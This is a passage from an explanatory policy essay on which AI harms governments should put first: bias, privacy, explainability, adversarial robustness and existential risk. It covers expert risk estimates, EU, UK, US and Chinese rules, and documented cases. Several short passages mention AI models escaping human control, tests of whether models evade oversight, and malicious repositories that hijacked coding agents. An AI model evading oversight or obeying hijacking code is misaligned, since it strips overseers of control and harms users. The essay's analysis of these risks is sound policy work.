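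Some participants seem to have reasoned in this way. One who rated discrimination thought that, even with mitigations, it would be a struggle to keep losses under $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years. They would build up from millions of wrong decisions about jobs, loans and insurance, without any single day looking like a disaster. Such steady losses are a legitimate reason to give bias priority, but few readers would picture them when they see the word "catastrophic".

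The team first set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. "Severe" still stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

Comparing different kinds of harm is even harder. A privacy breach that affects more than a million people counts as severe, and so does an event that kills several hundred thousand, though most people would prefer the breach. The top score, 5, covers both a million deaths and an "existential threat to humanity", even though an event that killed all eight billion people would be about 8,000 times as deadly as one that killed a million. We therefore can't determine from the study how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities concerns extinction, and it would be wrong to quote that figure as the chance that AI ends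 humanity.

The categories are also broad. The participant who feared $20 billion a year in losses was also thinking of governments that choose to discriminate, and named the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, as an example. That is a very different problem from a credit model that works poorly for one district. Someone who uses the discrimination rating to decide whether to audit banks is therefore using a score that partly reflects concern about state persecution.

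Participants also had no agreed baseline. One participant discussed eGFR, a formula that estimates kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, whose members then miss out on transplants and sometimes die waiting. The participant asked whether to count all these deaths, possibly dozens or hundreds a year, or only those beyond what the likely alternative would cause. That alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover.

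When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results online, Vasco Grilo raised the same difficulty in a reply. He wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they would barely change, AI might have become associated with these dangers without adding to them. The study can't settle this, because participants estimated only the harm from AI and not the harm that would happen without it. The difference matters for setting priorities because a rule on AI can do little about the part of a risk that doesn't depend on AI.

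### How far to trust the odds

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well be more worried than their colleagues. The team invited 826 experts through channels it could track, and 163 completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Participants also rated only their own specialities, and specialists may rate a danger higher than outsiders would. This second bias probably affects every category, so it would raise the probabilities more than it would change their order.

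Participants did not need a record of accurate forecasting. In earlier research, superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy on past questions, often gave extreme outcomes much lower odds than specialists did. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths or more. The Delphi team says its averages are within an order of magnitude of forecasting platforms' estimates. That is loose agreement, because a true figure of 2% would be within an order of magnitude of 12%.

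The answer format may have raised the low figures. People given five boxes may feel they should put something in each, and a cautious person who puts five points in the last box is recording a 5% chance of catastrophe. This might help explain why even the lowest-rated of the 24 risks stayed above 5% with mitigations. It can't be the whole explanation, since the participant who gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm and 30 for severe left the last box empty.

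Experts disagreed most about that last box, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which, unlike cybercrime, have no historical record on which to base an estimate. On misalignment, some participants expected systems that could carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure, while others replied that AI has no goals of its own. Few participants may hold a view close to the 17% average.

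It would also be a mistake to combine the probabilities, because the categories overlap and one event could set off several others. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding them up for this reason. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Only if those 18 were independent would the chance of at least one catastrophe be at least about 85% (1 − 0.9^18).

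In the same press release, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, says that the nuclear and aviation industries would not tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe. He is right, but safety estimates for aircraft draw on decades of accident records and engineering tests, while the Delphi study's figures summarise what a group of concerned people believe. The paper cautions that these figures are not calibrated frequencies. They are a good reason to investigate a risk, but a weaker basis for setting a precise legal threshold.

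The answers also predate the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Some participants would probably rate misalignment higher now.

### Where the next $10 million does most good

The Delphi study's closest measure of tractability is the difference between its two scenarios. With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, a cut of a little under half, and the chance from misalignment fell by about the same proportion. The chance from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, a cut of nearly three-fifths. Competitive dynamics therefore looked less likely than dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe, but mitigations reduced the risk from competitive dynamics by a larger proportion.

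The team gives two possible explanations for these reductions besides tractability. People might already be putting some of the mitigations in place, and a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. The reductions also come without cost estimates. The team described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, so one participant may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another a new regulator with hundreds of staff. A cut of ten percentage points that is a bargain at $10 million may be poor value at $10 billion if the same money would do more elsewhere.

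The written comments give more detail on the five issues, although each comes from one anonymous person. On privacy, a participant listed measures such as keeping less data, keeping it for less time, and not storing users' prompts by default. The participant expected these to make the worst breaches rarer, but thought substantial ones would stay common because people would use AI more. On security, another pointed out that a language model processes prompts from administrators and users in the same way, so defences have to sit outside the model, where some attacks will get past them. The same person expected more laws to require transparency and thought opaque systems would be very hard to make compliant. On bias, the participant who had put 30 points on severe harm lowered that to 20 after allowing for audits, better data and human oversight.

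Together, the comments are weak evidence for setting a budget, but they suggest that privacy measures are the most ready to implement and that explainability may be hard to achieve however much is spent.

Joe O'Brien and colleagues asked about tractability directly in 2025, when they had 53 experts score 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, both for importance and for what $10 million could achieve. Both scores matter because the good that an extra $10 million does is the size of the problem multiplied by the share of it that the money would remove.

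Suppose an official has $10 million to spend and two problems to choose from. The first is an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $100 billion, so its expected cost is $1 billion a year. The second is faulty credit models, which cost wrongly refused borrowers $200 million a year. All these figures are invented.

The attack is five times as large a problem as the faulty credit models. But $10 million of research into defences would reduce its likelihood only from 1% to 0.99%, a reduction worth $10 million a year, because the work is difficult and several teams are already doing it. Hardly anyone has audited the credit models, so spending the same money on audits would find the worst faults and remove a quarter of the losses, saving $50 million a year. The official should therefore pay for the audits first.

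The answer may change with the next grant. The first round of audits has found the easy faults, so spending a second $10 million on audits would prevent only another $8 million of losses a year. Spending it on research into the attack would prevent $10 million, so the second grant should go there. Neglectedness affects the order because the benefit of more funding depends on what has already been done. An official who considered only which problem was larger would have put both grants into research into the attack and prevented at most $20 million of expected losses a year, instead of $60 million.

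The result depends heavily on how effective the research is, which is the figure the official knows least about. If the research were ten times as effective, it would cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.9%, be worth $100 million a year and come first from the start. The official could check the losses from credit models against bank records, and could soon learn from a trial audit how many faults an auditor can find. No such trial exists for an attack that has never happened, so the official has to rely on the judgement of people who work on it. The cost of the attack is also uncertain, and if there were any chance that it could lead to extinction, $100 billion would be far too low.

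## Which issues have governments put first?

Governments seldom publicly rank AI problems, and a minister can warn of extinction in a speech without committing the government to act. Binding duties, agency mandates and deadlines are better evidence of priorities because someone has to spend money to meet them. By that standard, governments have made more law on privacy, bias and explanations than on loss of control. But since 2023, their newest agencies and agreements have mostly dealt with the most capable models, and the EU, the UK and the US have each postponed or dropped some of their work on bias.

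### From ethics principles to frontier models

Between 2019 and 2022, governments mostly wrote principles. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm (which included safety and security) in 60, and privacy in 47. In October 2022 the White House published its non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which had five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. None of the five was about losing control of AI.

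The emphasis changed in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration mainly about "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which they said could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed fairness, bias, privacy and explainability among the issues to address. The declaration wasn't binding, and the summit's more lasting effect was on institutions. Britain and the US both announced AI safety institutes around that time, and the participants backed the expert assessment that became the International AI Safety Report.

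### How the EU's AI Act divides the issues

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties on bias, data, explanation and robustness for "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Developers of the most advanced models also have duties on systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from those models. These duties apply whatever people use the models for.

Our bank's loan model is a high-risk use. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system, which would be the bank if it built the model. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative", so the bank could not ignore the shortage of borrowers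 from the second district in its records. The Act adds less on privacy because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies.

Two articles deal with explanations. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, here the bank, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This helps the clerk who sees only a score of 0.61, but it does not entitle the applicant to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, as the GDPR did for the Austrian mobile customer.

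The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers robustness, requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, including by poisoning the training data or crafting inputs that cause a mistake. An applicant who adjusts several figures to get over the cut-off seems to be an example. But the provider needs specific measures against these attacks only "where appropriate", which leaves much to interpretation. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in this article and in the one on the largest models, and noted that earlier work had paid them little attention.

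*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. According to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the threshold is more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, which already covered GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ordinary credit models use far less computation.

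The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so it could cover a model that discriminates as well as one that escapes control. Companies that follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance that the Commission released in July 2025, must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Neither bias nor privacy is among the four, though companies should also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

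The third draft, of March 2025, took discrimination off the compulsory list, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported. The drafters argued that the GDPR and other parts of the AI Act would deal with such risks better. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, doubted this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems and not to the models underneath, and that a system built on a very powerful model may not count as high-risk. Even when it does, the company that built it may be unable to remove a bias that comes from someone else's model. CDT also disputed the premise that bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but could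 also show more prejudice against it.

The drafters' division works reasonably well for the bank, because the provider of its loan model has duties on bias, but less well for general chatbots. A chatbot that advised women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men would probably not be high-risk, and its developer would have to assess this bias only if it counted as a systemic risk.

Companies covered by Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they follow the Code, which is voluntary. When the Code came out, Meta refused to sign it, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support. CSET thought signing would bring a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators would assume a signatory was obeying the law. EU legislators have since written that these codes grant no such presumption, though companies can still rely on them as evidence of compliance.

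### What applies in December 2026

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates. The table's matching of duties to issues is approximate.

| Duties | Main issues | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring and untargeted scraping of faces from the internet | privacy, bias | apply since February 2025 |
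| Systemic-risk duties for the largest models | existential risk, adversarial robustness | apply since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | privacy | apply since December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | bias, explainability, adversarial robustness, privacy | delayed to December 2, 2027 |
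| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | the same | delayed to August 2, 2028 |

The delays come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or "Digital Omnibus", which took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties on credit scoring were due to start. Legislators justified the delays by saying that the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Developers of the largest models must already assess systemic risks, while the bank has another year before the Act requires it to check its lending data for bias. This difference arose without anyone having to decide that bias matters less than loss of control.

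If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the new start date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A bank that launches a loan model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could so avoid the duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. On that reading, the right does not yet cover any decisions, although the GDPR still protects people like the Austrian customer.

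Companies have also been allowed to use sensitive data to look for bias before being required to look for it. The Omnibus lets them exceptionally process data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Our bank could use this permission now to compare refusal rates between ethnic groups, but the AI Act does not yet require it to.

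In the EU, a company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, against 3% for failing in its duties on high-risk uses or the largest models. These fines point to different priorities from the dates, which alone would suggest that the EU has put catastrophic risk first. The Omnibus postponed the bias duties but added bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators acted quickly on this present harm, where the remedy was a ban that needed no technical standards.

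### Britain's institute drops bias

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023, its mandate covered risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

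Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and he thought the public expected such an organisation to concentrate on them. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle's department would still handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through AI assurance, which checks that AI systems are safe and responsible.

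Critics doubted that this would be enough. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said it was unclear whether the government still planned to tackle harms it had promised to address. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

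Kyle's letter, sent ten days after the announcement, answers the complaint that no plan existed, but the plan looks small. The government launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in October 2023 with up to £400,000 in funding, whereas the taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million. The comparison is rough, because testing the most capable models is expensive and Britain's equality and data protection regulators also deal with bias. The institute was never a regulator and could not fine a bank for discrimination. But it could have run technical tests for bias in the most capable models, and Kyle named no other body with comparable access to them.

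Meyer (2025) suggested in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also stopped focusing on loss of control. Kyle contradicts this in his letter, where he cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report on the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" and adds that Britain must not ignore them. Bias is the only one of the five issues that Kyle excluded by name.

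Privacy and adversarial robustness are harder to separate from a security mandate. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, warned that adversaries could extract sensitive training data from models that armed forces use. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the government institute might investigate such weaknesses, but feared it would approve systems after superficial checks unless its evaluators were independent of AI companies.

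By late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was talking more about human control of AI than about crime. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says all nations should adopt the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Burnham plans to pursue this through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists three elements of the planned "Manchester Compact": people's ability to intervene, incident reporting, and independent safety checks.

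For now this is a diplomatic aim, and no country has signed the compact. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. British companies therefore have no statutory duty to keep AI under human control comparable to their binding duties on discrimination and privacy, which come mostly from laws that predate the current AI boom.

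### The United States: federal retreat, voluntary deadlines and state law

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had covered both the safety of powerful models and civil rights. In April he ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules, which prohibit practices that disproportionately harm one group, even unintentionally. A loan model that relies on postcodes could break such a rule.

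The administration's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. It also called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness, so bias clearly fell furthest in priority among the five issues. A separate order that month told agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". That is also a rule against bias, but it concerns political slant rather than unequal treatment of groups.

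The administration later changed its position on catastrophic risk, but its speeches did not reliably reflect the change. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

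The accord is voluntary, but it now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Neither date has passed, so it is too early to know whether the companies will comply or how strict the standards will be. An auditor could examine a model for bias or privacy leaks, but the deadlines do not require it.

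In the United States, binding rules on bias come mostly from older federal laws and from the states. Since the 1970s, federal law has required lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Illinois has gone further on AI in employment with House Bill 3773, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, so workers don't have to prove intent. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for those groups, and they must tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. Federal agencies have received instructions to play down rules based on discriminatory effect.

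California's law on catastrophic risk, Senate Bill 53, has the same start date. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage such risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is far below the million deaths that some studies use, so the law also covers disasters too small to be existential.

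In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of litigation may discourage other legislatures from passing laws like those in Illinois or California.

### China regulates present harms and plans for larger ones

China has binding rules on several of the five issues. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and lets people demand an explanation of those that significantly affect them. Interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and design models, and to protect users' personal information. These rules constrain companies that offer services to the public, but do much less about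 discrimination by the state, which was one of the concerns of the Delphi study participant who named the Uyghurs.

Official attention to catastrophic risk has grown. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, from development to use, the Chinese news outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). These are plans, so the standards don't bind companies yet.

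The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

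An essay in Qiushi carries more weight than an ordinary opinion article because officials read the journal for signs of what the leadership considers acceptable. But it does not require Chinese companies to test for loss of control. Such a requirement in the coming legislation would be much stronger evidence of a change in priorities.

### What the International AI Safety Report stopped covering

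Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and officials use it to decide which problems need attention, though it is not a law. The 2025 edition had chapters on both bias and privacy. It put bias under "malfunctions", along with loss of control, and warned that general-purpose AI can amplify social and political biases. It put privacy under "systemic risks", a term it used for broad effects on society, not for the legal category in the AI Act.

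The British politician Kyle cited that edition when discussing dangers from the models themselves, but Birtwistle cited its finding on bias to argue that the government was ignoring established harms.

The 2026 edition has no chapter on bias or privacy. The malfunctions it covers are unreliability and loss of control, and the systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The editors limited it to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, in keeping with the report's origins at Bletchley. This narrower scope is not a finding that bias had become less serious, but it may still influence priorities. A minister who read only the report's summary would have found both bias and loss of control assessed in 2025, but of the two, only loss of control in 2026.

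### The instruments compared

The table covers rules and programmes written for AI. General laws on privacy and discrimination, such as the GDPR, apply alongside them. "Absent" means an instrument sets no specific duty or task on an issue. The last column includes catastrophic risks such as loss of control, because none of these instruments deals with extinction alone.

| Instrument | Explainability | Data privacy | Adversarial robustness | Bias | Existential risk |
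|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | absent | binding | absent | binding | absent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | binding, but delayed | binding, but delayed | binding, but delayed | binding, but delayed | absent |
| EU AI Act, largest models | absent | binding only if a systemic risk | binding | binding only if a systemic risk | binding |
| EU Code of Practice | absent | voluntary | voluntary | voluntary | voluntary; loss of control always assessed |
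| UK AI Security Institute | absent | absent | voluntary | absent; excluded by name | voluntary |
| White House Accord, announced deadlines | absent | absent | absent | absent | voluntary, through general safety controls |
| Illinois House Bill 3773 | absent | absent | absent | binding | absent |
| California Senate Bill 53 | absent | absent | absent | absent | binding |
| China's interim rules on generative AI | absent | binding | absent | binding | absent |

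## What is the case for putting present harms first?

Five arguments support addressing present harms first. AI systems already hurt identifiable people. Officials can count those harms, so they can tell whether a policy is working. Courts and regulators already have powers to act. Nobody has a track record from which to forecast extinction. And AI companies may gain when the public worries about a distant danger instead of the companies' present duties. None of these arguments depends on extinction being impossible, and a person could accept the first three and reject the last.

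In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. In a well-known reply, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of large language models, argued that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present". They blamed the people and companies that deploy the systems, and thought it was wrong to focus on imaginary "powerful digital minds". The computer scientist Cal Newport says he is done with predictions, and thinks the effects of existing technologies are "more than enough to concern us for now" (Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*).

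### Four documented cases

The Dutch tax authority used a scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the claimant held Dutch nationality, and ruled that this was discriminatory. Staff treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded whole years of benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials initially counted about 26,000 wrongly accused parents. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December, and the state offered each wronged parent at least €30,000. The model contributed to the harm by picking people for checks, but officials and a harsh repayment law ruined them.

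A more recent case of alleged bias is closer to our bank. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. Its model had scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. No court ruled on the allegations.

For privacy, the clearest case is Clearview AI, an American firm that copied photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. In September 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million for illegally building a database of more than 30 billion photographs, showing an unknown number of people. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece had already fined the firm €20 million each. Clearview disputed that European privacy law applied to it. In March 2025 an American judge approved a class-action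 settlement that ties compensation to the company's success, giving the people affected a 23% stake because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment.

The worst documented harm from opacity occurred in Australia, where the "Robodebt" scheme compared people's welfare payments with their tax records from 2015 to 2019. Where it had no payslips, it spread annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those on benefits. The debt letters did not explain this averaging, and recipients had to disprove the debts with payslips that were sometimes years old. The government used averaging to claim at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. The government refunded or cancelled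 the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Robodebt involved no machine learning, and its formula can be stated in one sentence. Interpretability research would not have helped its victims, who needed an official to tell them how the government had calculated their debts.

The example of adversarial failure is smaller. ID.me verifies identities for American public agencies by comparing the photograph on an identity document with a selfie. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man from New Jersey forged driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. He filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California and collected at least $3.4 million, according to ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems kept by the American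 non-profit MITRE. The state lost the money, the people whose identities he stole had false claims in their names, and a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison.

Attackers have begun to target newer systems too. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) lists malicious code repositories that hijacked coding agents. But these attacks do not yet have a documented group of victims comparable to the 433,000 Australians, so an official who ranked the four issues only by documented victims would put adversarial robustness last.

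### What officials can learn by counting

When a policy targets a present harm, regulators can find its mistakes quickly, before they do much damage. Suppose a regulator finds that a bank approves equally reliable borrowers from two districts at rates 20 percentage points apart, and orders it to collect better data on the second district. A year later, the regulator measures the gap again. If it has fallen to eight points, the policy is probably helping. If it hasn't moved, the regulator can try something else.

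No such test exists for a policy against extinction. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If a policy cuts the risk to 0.1% a year, the chance rises to 99%. A decade with no catastrophe is therefore almost as likely without the policy as with it, so officials could spend ten years and a lot of money without learning whether the policy had worked.

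The best reply uses the same arithmetic. A risk of 1% a year comes to about one in four over thirty years, yet a ministry that funds only what it can evaluate would spend nothing on it, however bad the outcome. Officials tend to favour whatever appears in their statistics, so a measurable harm can take priority over a larger one even if nobody has judged it more serious.

Officials can partly avoid this problem by measuring the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. They can test whether a model can evade oversight, or how long a hospital takes to recover from a cyberattack. Such tests don't give the probability of extinction, but they can show whether a safeguard works. The argument from measurement therefore favours policies that produce feedback. More of these policies address present harms, but some address catastrophic risks.

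### Laws that already apply

In 2023 Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The cases above support her. The Dutch regulator used privacy law, Australian claimants brought a class action, and American prosecutors charged the man with the wigs with ordinary fraud. None of them needed an AI statute or a definition of intelligence. A government that wants results this year can give its existing agencies more staff.

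Sometimes the rules exist but officials don't apply them. At a Washington panel in September 2026, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said a data centre in Memphis had harmed people living nearby. Duffy said the existing permit process would have protected them, but it was cut short in the rush to support AI (Hendrix 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). Duffy thinks good AI governance now largely means "returning to the fundamentals".

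Present harms are easier to address because the tools already exist, but they are also less neglected, since privacy regulators, equality bodies and courts already work on them. The value of an extra official depends on whether those institutions are doing their job, and they have often been slow. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, ran for four years, and its victims were still negotiating compensation six years after it ended.

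A harder objection is that most of these tools apply after the harm is done. Damages compensate people only if someone is left to sue and the company can pay. Clearview could not pay in full even for misusing photographs. A company that caused a million deaths would go bankrupt before it had compensated the families, and extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim. So ordinary law's success with bias and privacy is no reason to expect it to cope with a catastrophe.

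### Forecasts without a track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can price fire risk using its base rate, the frequency of past house fires, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to provide one. Physicists can predict an asteroid's path without data on past collisions, but no theory of comparable precision covers AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, and experts' estimates vary widely.

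Kapoor and Narayanan later made this a point about the burden of proof. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they write that precautionary rules restrict people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but think it needs a stronger justification, particularly where a less restrictive policy could address the same risk. One can hold this view and still care about safety. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, also separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

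The lack of a base rate doesn't show that the risk is low. Nobody had a base rate for nuclear war in 1944. Humans can never have one for human extinction, because anyone compiling the record would belong to a species that has survived so far. Without precedents, the justified range of estimates is wider, and it could widen upwards as easily as downwards. Planning as if the risk were zero is also a forecast, and it has no better track record than a forecast of 5%.

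Some sceptics give a reason to put the number low. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build an AI system too capable for people to control, or whether one is possible, and that we are "many, many key technical innovations away". This is a better argument than the lack of a base rate because it is about how the technology works. But it is also a prediction about the speed of research. Newport dismisses the companies' answer, that AI will make the missing innovations itself, as an idea from the 1960s, but the idea's age doesn't show that it is wrong.

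### Who gains from talk of extinction

Several critics charge that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect us from it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the policy debate in September 2026, and that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern.

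These complaints rest on an argument about accountability. When a bank's model wrongly refuses a borrower, the borrower can identify the bank responsible, and a regulator can ask who approved the model. When people describe AI as a mind that might escape, blame shifts to the machine, and its maker starts to look like a bystander, or even a rescuer. Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". A company might also prefer rules for hypothetical future systems because its current products would pass them.

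Money is also involved, because a claim that AI is now building better AI would presumably interest investors. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a report that Anthropic had commissioned on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic was about to list its shares, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR said Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence on the grounds that it might help competitors (Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*), so readers can't check it.

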